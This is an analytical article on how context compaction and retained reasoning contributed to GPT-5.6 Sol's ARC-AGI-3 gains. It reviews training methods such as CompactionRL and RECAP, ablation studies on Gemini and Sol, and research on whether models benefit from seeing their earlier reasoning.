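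Figures from Fetch Rewards suggest that the automatic mode can keep a lot of text. The company's test program sent passages of *Moby-Dick* and, on every turn, resent the whole conversation on top of the history the server already had. Each request was about 2,900 tokens longer than the last. Subtracting the new request from the total on the turn after each of the five compactions leaves about 121,000 tokens, with almost no variation. Turns with a compaction produced only about 785 more output tokens than the others, so most of the 121,000 tokens were probably original messages, which the server may have kept up to a fixed limit. A game might shrink much further, because this conversation consisted almost entirely of user messages and the model was older than Sol.

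### A worked example

Suppose each turn of a game adds 5,000 tokens, about 4,100 for the frame and 900 for the model's reasoning and reply, and compaction reduces a full context to 10,000 tokens. The 900 and the 10,000 are assumptions, since OpenAI has published neither figure for Sol. The context then reaches OpenAI's limit of 175,000 tokens on turn 35. This limit holds about as many frames as the old limit of 175,000 characters, because each cell in a frame takes one token.

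| After turn | Rolling truncation: tokens | Rolling truncation: turns in view | Compaction: tokens | Compaction: what the model has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1–10 | 50,000 | Turns 1–10 in full |
| 35 | 175,000 | 1–35 | 175,000, then 10,000 | Condensed version of turns 1–35 |
| 36 | 175,000 | 2–36 | 15,000 | Condensed 1–35, turn 36 in full |
| 50 | 175,000 | 16–50 | 85,000 | Condensed 1–35, turns 36–50 in full |
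| 68 | 175,000 | 34–68 | 175,000, then 10,000 | Condensed version of turns 1–68 |
| 100 | 175,000 | 66–100 | 170,000 | Condensed 1–68, turns 69–100 in full |

Both columns for rolling truncation use 5,000 tokens per turn to keep the comparison simple, although the original harness kept no private reasoning.

Once the context is full, rolling truncation keeps it full, because the harness deletes only enough to make room for the next turn. Compaction shrinks the context sharply, and it then grows again for 33 turns. OpenAI considers this a second advantage, besides the longer memory, because a fuller window can slightly impair a model's performance.

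Compaction sometimes leaves the model with less detail than rolling truncation does. After turn 36, a model under rolling truncation still has 35 complete turns in its context, while a model with compaction has one, plus a condensed account of the other 35. If the model needs the exact position of an object on turn 30, rolling truncation is better unless the condensed account includes it. By turn 100, though, a model under rolling truncation has nothing from the first 65 turns except what it copied into its later notes.

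The second compaction condenses a context that begins with the result of the first, so what the model learned on turn 5 has now been shortened twice. In a long game, it would be shortened many more times. The number of compactions depends heavily on how much text each one keeps. The next table again assumes 5,000 tokens per turn, with a game of 425 turns, which was Sol's average in the official run.

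| Assumed size after compaction | Turns until the next one | Compactions in the game | Typical context size after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 33 | 12 | about 93,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 25 | 16 | about 113,000 |
| 120,000 tokens | 11 | 36 | about 148,000 |

The last row uses roughly the context size that remained after compaction in the Fetch Rewards test. If compaction shrank Sol's contexts no further than that, its window would have been mostly full for most of the game, leaving little of OpenAI's second advantage.

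### What nobody outside OpenAI can read

OpenAI encrypts compaction items, so developers receive them but cannot read them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) describes the items as "Designed for continuation, not inspection" and advises developers not to build anything that depends on the items' contents.

OpenAI has described those contents in more than one way. In its post on ARC-AGI-3, it says that it summarises conversations that grow too long. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which could mean something other than ordinary prose. The token counts make a written summary more likely. In the example on the endpoint's reference page, the compaction pass produces 438 output tokens, 64 of them for reasoning, which is about what we would expect if the model thought briefly and then wrote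 a few paragraphs.

In either case, nobody outside OpenAI can check which rules of a game survived compaction. Suppose Sol has learned in cd82 that the third action rotates the container, and it takes that action again shortly after a compaction. It may have lost the rule, or it may still have the rule and be rotating the container on purpose. A researcher could ask the model to list the game's rules, but the question and answer would become part of the context and could change how it plays. OpenAI could compare the decrypted items with the games, but it has published no such comparison for Sol.

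Encryption also makes the result harder to repeat. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.2 guide that the internal logic of compaction may change, so someone who reran Sol with the same threshold could get a different kind of summary without knowing it.

### When OpenAI began training models for it

Any model that can write a summary can use some form of compaction. Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, describes an early version in Codex. The user typed a command, the model wrote a readable summary of the conversation, and Codex continued from that summary. Codex later switched to the compact endpoint and called it automatically when the history passed a limit.

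On 19 November 2025, OpenAI announced its first model trained for compaction, GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows. The model compacted its session whenever it approached the context window's limit, until it finished the task. OpenAI had seen it work on a single task for more than 24 hours.

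Three weeks later, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 offered developers compaction through the endpoint. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* calls GPT-5.4 the "first mainline model trained to support compaction", where "mainline" means general-purpose rather than coding. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.2 could therefore use compaction before the company had trained a general-purpose model for it.

GPT-5.6 Sol came after both of these models. According to the ARC-AGI-3 post, OpenAI trains its models with both summarised conversations and retained reasoning. OpenAI also trains its latest models to produce compaction items, according to its post about the Responses API. The new harness therefore put Sol in conditions much closer to those it was trained in.

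A model has to learn two skills for compaction. When it writes a summary, it has to judge what it will need later. It also has to continue from the summary without starting over or trusting it too much. A model that has always had its full history in context has practiced neither skill. OpenAI hasn't published how it teaches them, but two research groups have published their own methods and tested them on open models.

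### Training the summary through the result

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses two models from the Chinese company Z.AI. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window, the program prompts the model to summarize the task, the work so far, the errors and what remains to be done. The new context contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. A run can include up to three compactions.

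To test how much the summary matters, the first experiment kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working model and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. It used a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 55.5% of the tasks with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own, and 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap between the best and worst summariser is 13 tasks, with only about one compaction per task. Some of that gap may come from better ideas as well as better memory, since the request for a summary also invites the summariser to propose a next step.

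CompactionRL uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write summaries. The model attempts a task, a program checks whether it succeeded, and the training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Li and colleagues treat the words of a summary as choices too, so if the final code passes the tests, the reward applies to the summaries as well as to the rest of the work. They don't score the summaries separately, because a hand-written rule might reward the wrong details.

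It is hard to work out how much credit an early summary deserves for a success that comes much later, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Compaction makes it worse because it divides one long attempt into segments, and training handles each segment separately. If a simple method put the final reward at the end of every segment, an early summary would get as much credit as if the success had followed immediately.

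CompactionRL corrects for this distance. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the attempt is going at each point, and the method uses these estimates to calculate how much better or worse each token was than expected. For token $i$ in segment $s$, call this local value $A_{s,i}^{\text{loc}}$. The corrected value is

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A_{s,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a number just below 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 more tokens of work would keep about 37% of its local value. The formula is an approximation, which Li and colleagues chose because an exact calculation would have to process the segments one after another.

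The training also weights every token equally. If it weighted every segment equally instead, a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of coding, and attempts with more compactions would count more than attempts with fewer.

The results below are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. "Flash" is GLM-4.7-Flash and "Air" is the larger GLM-4.5-Air.

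| Extra training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | On | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | Off | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | On | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, but no training on the summaries | On | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
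| Full CompactionRL | On | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The fourth row is the best evidence that a model may need training for compaction. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Flash did worse on both tests when Li and colleagues switched compaction on. Air did better with it on, so not every model has this problem. Both models did best after full CompactionRL.

Training the summaries themselves added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench it added less than two points for each model, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the correction for distance had a larger effect on SWE-bench, lowering Air's score from 66.4% to 63.0%. Without the equal weighting of tokens, the score fell to 60.0%.

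Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 after CompactionRL and 3.30 after training without compaction. On the tasks where both models compacted, success rose from 28.6% to 38.1%. The better summaries may have helped, but CompactionRL had also trained the model to work from summaries, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The sample also seems small, since those percentages would fit 6 and 8 successes in 21 tasks.

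These gains don't translate directly into points on ARC-AGI-3. In these tests, a run without compaction ended when the window was full, so compaction also gave the model more room to work. The original ARC harness instead let the model keep playing with a shortened view. Li and colleagues also trained and tested a model with a window twice as large and no compaction. It solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 66.4% for CompactionRL, so extra room alone doesn't explain the result. Z.AI has since used the method to train its much larger model GLM-5.2.

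### Training the summary to preserve behaviour

Success or failure is still a crude signal of a summary's quality. A model can write an excellent summary and then fail because of an unrelated mistake fifty steps later, and CompactionRL may then make that kind of summary less likely. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct test, which checks whether the model acts after reading the summary as it would have with the full history.

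To measure this, they let the model continue from the compacted context and then calculate how likely each of its next tokens would have been with the original history in view. In cd82, for example, a model that can see the earlier turns might be nearly certain to rotate the container next. If the summary leaves out what the third action does, the model that reads it will be much less certain. Jiang and colleagues call the total difference behaviour distortion:

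$$D = \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $h$ is the full history, $\tilde{h}$ is the compacted one, and $s_j$ is everything that has happened since the compaction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

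RECAP uses this measure to reward summaries that cause little distortion and to train the model's later actions towards the choices it would have made with the full history. Both signals supplement the usual reward for solving the task. They need no additional attempts, because the program only has to score text the model has already produced.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with up to three compactions per task. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions that the model answers by searching a fixed collection of documents.

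| Training | Window | Compaction | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 tokens | Off | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| None | 32,000 tokens | On | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | 32,000 tokens | On | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000 tokens | On | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task reward only | 128,000 tokens | Off | 63.8% | 55.5% |

Without extra training, the model did worse with a small context window and compaction than with a window four times as large. On both BrowseComp-Plus and SWE-bench, it did best when it could keep everything in context. RECAP made up most of the difference from that result on BrowseComp-Plus, but only about half on SWE-bench.

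Adding only a reward for the summaries to the task reward lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus to 56.7% and lengthened the summaries from an average of 1,146 tokens to 1,788. Adding only the training of later actions raised the score to 60.3% and shortened the summaries to 468 tokens. So a model can gain a good deal from learning to use a summary, even a much shorter one. CompactionRL's summaries, however, became longer and more detailed during training, which suggests that length is a poor guide to quality.

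The gain on SWE-bench also depended on how strongly RECAP weighted the new signals. Jiang and colleagues tried four weights and chose the one that performed best on a separate set of problems. Two of the other three scored 46.3% and 46.5% in the final test, slightly below the score from training with the task reward alone.

Preserving behaviour also has a limit, because it preserves the player's mistakes. If a player with the full history relies on a false rule, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59, a summary with no distortion will lead it to act on the same rule. Only the reward for solving the task favours dropping the rule.

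## How much of the gain comes from compaction?

OpenAI changed two settings at once and published one score from before the change and one from after it. Two settings that can each be on or off make four conditions, so half of the results are missing:

| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 13.3% | Unpublished |
| Reasoning retained | Unpublished | 38.3% |

Sol's score rose 25.0 points, from 13.3% with neither change to 38.3% with both, but these two scores give almost no information about how much of the gain came from compaction and how much from retained reasoning. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Sol had scored 30% with retained reasoning alone and 15% with compaction alone. If OpenAI had retained the reasoning first, adding compaction would have raised the score from 30% to 38.3%, a gain of 8.3 points. If it had added compaction first, that would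 have raised the score from 13.3% to 15%, a gain of 1.7 points. The average over the two orders is 5.0 points.

A developer who already retains reasoning and is thinking of adding compaction wants to know the 8.3. A developer whose provider doesn't return the reasoning at all wants the 1.7. The average is for someone who only wants to divide the credit, and it is also what the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, gives for two contributors. If $R$ is the score with retained reasoning alone and $C$ is the score with compaction alone, compaction's average contribution in points is

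$$\frac{(38.3 - R) + (C - 13.3)}{2} = 12.5 + \frac{C - R}{2}$$

So compaction gets more than half of the credit if the score with compaction alone is higher than the score with retained reasoning alone, and less than half if it is lower. The next table shows the split for four pairs of fictional scores.

| Fictional score: reasoning alone | Fictional score: compaction alone | Compaction added first | Compaction added second | Average |
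|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 1.7 points | 8.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 15% | 30% | 16.7 points | 23.3 points | 20.0 points |
| 30% | 30% | 16.7 points | 8.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 15% | 15% | 1.7 points | 23.3 points | 12.5 points |

All four rows fit OpenAI's results equally well. OpenAI seems to have added retained reasoning first, so any unpublished score it has for a single setting is probably for retained reasoning alone. That score would show how much compaction adds on top of retained reasoning, which ranges from 8.3 to 23.3 points in these examples.

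### Why the settings affect each other

There is good reason to expect each setting to do little without the other, as in the last row of the table. Retained reasoning fills the window faster, so under rolling truncation the model can see its reasoning for recent moves but loses even more of the early game. With compaction but no retained reasoning, the model has to write its summary from grids, moves and short replies, so it must work out again why it made each move before it can record what it learned.

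But each setting can also provide some of the other's benefit. To write a summary, a model has to reason about everything still in its context and write down its conclusions. The summary stays in the context, so it preserves some of that reasoning even if the harness discards the original. Retained reasoning can likewise preserve information from earlier moves, because a model may repeat its earlier conclusions in later reasoning. A rule can survive this way long after the harness has dropped the move that revealed it. If the settings overlap like this, either one alone would achieve much of the gain, as in the third row.

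Nothing about the design of the settings tells us which effect is stronger. It could easily differ between games.

### From one ARC Prize harness to the other

The best attempt to separate the two used a different company's model. In October 2026, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high thinking level, in ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses and in two configurations between them:

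- **Standard.** The harness discards the private reasoning, drops the oldest turns at 175,000 characters, and invites the model to write notes in its replies.
- **Summaries with notes.** The harness no longer drops old turns. When a request reaches 175,000 tokens, the model writes a summary, which replaces the history.
- **Summaries only.** The harness still summarises, but its prompt no longer invites notes.
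- **Provider Adapter.** The harness summarises and also sends back the model's private reasoning. Its prompt doesn't invite notes either.

Lencevicius had to remove the invitation to write notes at some step, because the Provider Adapter harness has never included it. Lencevicius removed it before adding the private reasoning, so that the last step would test, as nearly as possible, only the reasoning.

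The study used four of the 25 public games, chosen in advance by a rule. They were the only games where ARC Prize's two published runs cost at most $60 each, the Provider Adapter harness scored at least 20 points more than Standard, and the Standard run ended normally. The study counted one run per game in each configuration.

| Game | Standard | Summaries with notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
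|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| sb26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| r11l | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| cd82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The gap between the two ARC Prize harnesses is 62.6 points. Replacing truncation with summaries, and changing nothing else, recovered 53.8 points, or 86% of the gap. Removing the invitation to write notes then lost 26.8 points, and retaining the private reasoning gained 35.5, or 57% of the gap. The shares for summaries and reasoning add up to more than 100% because the step between them lowered the score, so citing compaction's 86% without reasoning's 57% would be misleading.

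A second estimate compares Standard directly with summaries only. The mean rises from 9.2 to 36.3, which is 43% of the gap. This comparison changes two things at once, but its advantage is that the Provider Adapter harness doesn't prompt the model to take notes either.

The notes probably matter so much because they let the model retain its reasoning manually. A conclusion written in the model's reply becomes part of the visible history, so the next summary can include it. The Standard harness drops the note along with its turn, which happened very quickly in these four games. In the configurations with summaries, Gemini's history reached 175,000 tokens about every six or seven moves. Each token of this text represents at least one character, so the Standard harness, which is limited to 175,000 characters, can hardly have shown more than the last six or seven moves.

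The means hide large differences between games. In sb26, summaries were enough for a perfect score with or without notes, so retained reasoning couldn't improve it. In ft09, the model needed summaries plus either the notes or its private reasoning. In r11l, Gemini cleared two of the six levels in every configuration, which limits the score to at most 3/21, or 14.3%. Every human tester finished r11l, so Gemini's difficulty with this game seems to have little to do with memory.

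The remaining game, cd82, is the one in OpenAI's video. Gemini cleared two levels with summaries only, four with summaries and notes, and all six in the Provider Adapter harness. The run with notes ended in an error when the model repeatedly sent replies without a usable action, so its score of 41.1 may understate how well Gemini can do in this game with summaries and notes. Still, cd82 is the study's clearest case where retained reasoning added something that summaries had not.

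### How much weight the Gemini results can bear

Lencevicius acknowledges that the result is not very firm. The biggest problem is ft09 with summaries only. The first run of this configuration scored 28.6 and ended in an error. Its replacement scored 71.4 and also ended in an error, because the model used up its output budget on reasoning and returned an empty summary. Lencevicius then raised the budget, having already seen how many levels the run had cleared, and allowed one more run, which scored 18.1 and is the one reported in the table.

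If the run that scored 71.4 counts instead, as it would have under the original rules, the mean for the summaries-only condition rises from 36.3 to 49.7. Replacing that one run in one game increases the share of the gap recovered by summaries without notes from 43% to 65% and reduces the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35%.

The Standard harness also gave erratic results in ft09, where two runs scored 58.2 and 18.1 with nothing changed between them. Both reached the 12-hour time limit. Using the first run in every case instead of any replacement shrinks the gap to 52.6 points. Summaries with notes then recover about 71% of the gap, and summaries alone about 33%.

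| Which runs count | Summaries with notes | Summaries only | Retained reasoning, added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 86% | 43% | 57% |
| ft09 under the original rules | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| First run in every case | 71% | 33% | 67% |
| ft09 left out | 79% | 64% | 36% |

Each entry is a share of the gap between the two harnesses. Summaries account for a large share in every row when the model also takes notes. Their share without notes varies by a factor of two, as does the share from retained reasoning.

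The results also call for caution because the summary budget varied between runs, and the configurations ran on different days against a model that Google could have updated. Lencevicius chose games in which the Provider Adapter harness was already known to help, so a typical game would probably show a smaller gap. The last step introduced the private reasoning and the provider's own message format together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

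The most serious limit for this question is that Lencevicius never ran Gemini with retained reasoning and rolling truncation. Three components that can each be on or off make eight configurations, of which the study covers four, and all of its comparisons add compaction before retained reasoning. The results therefore estimate compaction's value only when it is added first, whereas OpenAI's post suggests adding it to a model that already retains its reasoning.

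Lencevicius also used ARC Prize's published Gemini runs on all 25 public games to check when the two harnesses' results begin to differ. Retained reasoning can help from the second move, but compaction cannot help until the context window is full, so an advantage that appeared only late would point towards compaction. On levels 1 and 2, Gemini cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached in the Standard harness and 47 of 50 in the Provider Adapter harness. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 in the Standard harness and 63 of 75 in the Provider Adapter harness.

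The advantage looks larger late in the game, at 26 percentage points compared with 11 early on. But players must clear the levels in order, so each run can fail at most one level, and these rates mostly reflect where the runs stopped. The early levels were also easy, which left little room for improvement. If the harness drops turns after a handful of moves, truncation starts during level 1, so the timing of the advantage is poor evidence of its cause.

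### The test on Sol itself

Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the same 25 public games that OpenAI used. They started from ARC Prize's published result and added the parts of their own harness, VISTA, one after another. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Configuration | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness with text grids | 13.3 | |
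| Images instead of text grids | 47.3 | +34.0 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7 | +4.3 |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8 | +14.2 |
| Two files for notes | 70.1 | +4.2 |
| Stored frames that the model can retrieve | 94.1 | +24.1 |
| Exact pixel values on request | 99.0 | +4.9 |

Only the fourth row involves compaction. Before this step, the harness made a separate request for each action and truncated the history. Afterwards, Sol played the game in a single continuous conversation, and OpenAI's compaction ran whenever the context reached its limit. A continuous conversation in Codex also retains the model's reasoning. The step is therefore close to OpenAI's change and has the same drawback, because it introduced retained reasoning and compaction together.

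It is still the closest anyone else has come to repeating OpenAI's experiment. Retained reasoning and compaction together again raised Sol's score, but by 14.2 points (a factor of 1.3) instead of 25.0 (a factor of 2.9). If retained reasoning alone did not lower the score, then adding compaction to it contributed at most 14.2 points here.

The difference in size may come from the images. An image takes about 308 tokens, far fewer than a text grid. If every move set off a seven-frame animation, a context of 200,000 tokens would hold about 90 moves with images and about seven with text. A model that can see its last 90 moves loses much less information to truncation, so compaction has less to make up for.

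In the second row, switching from text grids to images raised Sol's score by 34 points to 47.3%, even though the harness still discarded all private reasoning. That is higher than Sol's score with OpenAI's two settings and text grids. Han and colleagues suspect that part of the gain came from images using fewer tokens. Their finding that Sol performed about the same when the complete VISTA harness used text grids instead of images supports this explanation. If Sol simply understood images better than grids, it should have done clearly worse with text there too. Images seem to have helped most when the harness had no other way to preserve earlier history.

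So a good part of Sol's trouble in the original harness probably came from seeing only a short history of the game, which is the problem compaction addresses. This is the best evidence for compaction that uses Sol itself, but it is indirect. A longer history of actual frames is not the same as a summary of them, and Sol gained another 24 points when it could retrieve old frames exactly. The first comparison is also less controlled than the rest, because ARC Prize ran its baseline through OpenAI's API, while Han and colleagues ran everything else through Codex. Han and colleagues advise treating the baseline as an outside reference.

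They also varied how often compaction happened by changing the context limit. With the complete harness, lowering the limit from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 reduced the score by only 0.4 points, and raising it to 780,000 brought no improvement. This is weak evidence about the value of compaction, because the model could also consult its notes and every old frame. It does suggest that the exact size of the context window matters very little when the model has a reliable record elsewhere.

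Han and colleagues report repeated runs only for the complete harness, which scored between 98.9 and 99.2 on ARC-AGI-3. Scores near 100 have little room to vary, so this small spread doesn't show how much scores in the middle of the table would vary between runs. Differences of four or five points there could be due to chance. The 14.2-point difference probably isn't, but its size is uncertain.

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra don't show how much each setting contributed either, because the Provider Adapter harness again turned on both together.

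### Does retained reasoning help in other tasks?

If models generally gain little from seeing their old reasoning, compaction becomes the more likely explanation for Sol's improvement. Results from other tasks are mixed, and several fit poorly with OpenAI's account.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates the benefit of reasoning before an action from the benefit of seeing old reasoning. Agents had to move unlocked files into an archive while a background program kept locking and unlocking files. The program announced which file it had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history, which was always visible. The experiment measured how often the agent tried to move or delete a locked file.

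With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoning before each command cut such mistakes by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning in context cut them by another 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping the reasoning helped more, reducing the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old reasoning could also mislead the model. In one test, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and the program then locked it. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its notes, and in 10 if it could not. The model responded to the change more often when it reasoned again before acting, but far from always.

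Sol reasoned before every action in both harnesses, so OpenAI's comparison did not test the large benefit this study found from reasoning before acting. OpenAI changed only whether Sol could see its old reasoning, and that made almost no difference in the study's short episodes. But the agents in the file task could always rebuild a lost conclusion from the full history, while Sol often could not because the harness had dropped the evidence too. Sol's games also lasted hundreds of moves, instead of eight or sixteen. Both differences should make retained reasoning more valuable in ARC-AGI-3.

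The effect also depends heavily on the model. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tasks from BFCL, a public benchmark in which a model uses software tools to carry out a user's requests over several turns. The researchers deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns and kept the actions and their results.

| Model | Solved with reasoning kept | Solved with reasoning deleted | Benefit of keeping it, in points |
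|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | +51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | +16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | +1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 |

Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the three models with 32 billion parameters had very different results without their earlier reasoning. One lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. Li, Jia and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, and the Qwen3 results fit. According to Mouseli and Moayedi, the standard chat format for Qwen3 removes reasoning from earlier turns, so these models normally work without it. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. If training is the cause, Sol should lose points when that reasoning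 is removed, but nobody has shown this directly.

The studies disagree even for Qwen3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also used the multi-turn BFCL tasks and found that retaining reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by roughly 3 to 5%. Li, Jia and colleagues found no clear difference. Effects of this size seem to depend on details of the set-up.

Success rates can also hide extra actions that ARC-AGI-3 would count. In one of the BFCL tasks, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls when it could see its earlier reasoning and 410 when it could not. It completed the task both times, so the success rate was unaffected. If those calls had been moves in a game, ARC Prize would have given almost no credit for the 410-call attempt. A model's success rate may hold up after it loses its reasoning only because the test doesn't penalize repeated work.

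Wisznia and colleagues found that discarding reasoning caused large losses on HotpotQA but had no clear effect for any of four Qwen3 models on the science experiments in ScienceWorld. Success rates on ScienceWorld differed by less than four points, with margins of error that include zero. ScienceWorld is a game of many steps, so it resembles ARC-AGI-3 more than HotpotQA's factual questions do, but its results give OpenAI's explanation less support.

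The last study raises a different difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-Flash pursue goals in four kinds of conversation. They compared ordinary chat without the model's earlier reasoning, ordinary chat with it, and a setup in which the model kept its reasoning and spoke through tool calls.

| Outcome | Chat, reasoning discarded | Chat, reasoning retained | Tool calls, reasoning retained |
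|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support score | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Average donation obtained | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

In ordinary chat, retained reasoning made three of the four outcomes slightly worse and improved only the bargaining. With tool calls, the model did best on all four. So retained reasoning can appear useless or valuable depending on the format of the conversation.

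That matters for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI, Lencevicius, and Han and colleagues all changed the format of the conversation when they retained the reasoning. OpenAI rebuilt its harness on a different API. Lencevicius's last step introduced the provider's message format together with the retained reasoning, and Han and colleagues moved from single requests to one long conversation of tool calls. Some of the gain that looks like an effect of retained reasoning may therefore come from a format the model has had more practice with, and not from either of OpenAI's two settings.

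There is less doubt that dropping old turns hurts performance. Besides the experiments above, Lencevicius cites work by Mehta and Datta on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Agents succeeded in 56.7% of attempts with their full history and in 22.0% when the harness dropped old material. Keeping the agent's plan in view did not close the gap. The gap indicates how much performance there is for compaction to recover, but not how much of it a summary would recover.

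### The best available estimate

The only direct estimate is for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four selected games. Adding compaction before retained reasoning recovered 86% of the difference between ARC Prize's harnesses when the model was invited to take notes, and 43% when it wasn't. Allowing for the disputed runs widens the range to between about a third and nearly nine-tenths. Applied to OpenAI's 25.0-point gain, 43% to 86% would be about 11 to 21 points.

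This calculation shows how large the effect could be, but it isn't a measurement of Sol, and compaction's share of Sol's gain could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because OpenAI trains Sol to write and use compacted histories, while Gemini's summaries came from a general request in ARC Prize's harness. Sol also improved a lot with images, without any retained reasoning, which suggests that much of what it needed was a longer memory of the game. The share could be smaller because Sol's training makes it likely that losing its reasoning hurt it badly, and OpenAI saw its play improve once the reasoning was restored, apparently before compaction was turned on.

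Compaction probably produced a substantial part of Sol's gain. Half is a reasonable guess, though a quarter or three-quarters wouldn't be surprising. The lower part of that range is more likely when counting only what compaction added once Sol could already see its earlier reasoning, unless the retained reasoning filled the context window so quickly that it was of little use without compaction.

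## Why did the model need fewer tokens?

"Efficiency" can mean four things in these games. A model can make fewer moves, which is what ARC Prize scores. It can write fewer output tokens, which include its private reasoning. It can read fewer input tokens, which the provider counts again at every request. The run can also cost less, depending on both token counts and the price of each kind of token. OpenAI reported only that Sol's output tokens fell to about a sixth.

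The number of tool calls and the amount of reasoning can move in opposite directions. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026), the model Kimi K2.6 worked on fixing software bugs while another model repeatedly shortened Kimi's earlier reasoning. Kimi made 19.8% more tool calls than usual but wrote 13.8% less reasoning, and the whole job cost 5.0% less.

### Moves, and tokens per move

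Total output is the number of moves multiplied by the average output per move. If Sol made as many moves in the new harness as in the old one, it wrote a sixth as much per move. If it made half as many moves, it wrote a third as much per move, and if it made 50% more moves, it wrote a ninth as much.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of moves, and better play doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a game has six levels and a human baseline of 94 actions per level, the average for the public games. A player who matches the baseline on level 1 and then gets stuck on level 2 until ARC Prize's cut-off, at five times the baseline, makes 94 + 5 × 94 = 564 moves. A player who matches the baseline on all six levels also makes 564 moves, but scores 100% instead of 4.8%. So Sol could have wasted far fewer moves and still made about as many in total, because it reached more levels.

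Much of the fall therefore probably came from Sol thinking less before each move. OpenAI likewise says that once Sol could see its earlier reasoning, it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. This would explain the whole sixfold fall only if five-sixths of what Sol wrote in the old harness was avoidable. That share is large, but not absurd for a model at maximum reasoning effort that had to work out the same rules hundreds of times.

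Sol needed fewer tokens because it retained its reasoning. Once the context window is full, compaction keeps Sol from losing its reasoning about the early levels.

Compaction probably matters more for wasted moves and stalled levels, because avoiding them often depends on something the player learned long ago. A stalled level lowers the score and also uses many tokens, since the model can make hundreds of moves on it and presumably reasons longer than usual before each one because it hasn't worked out what to do. OpenAI credits compaction with a higher score and some of the fall in output tokens.

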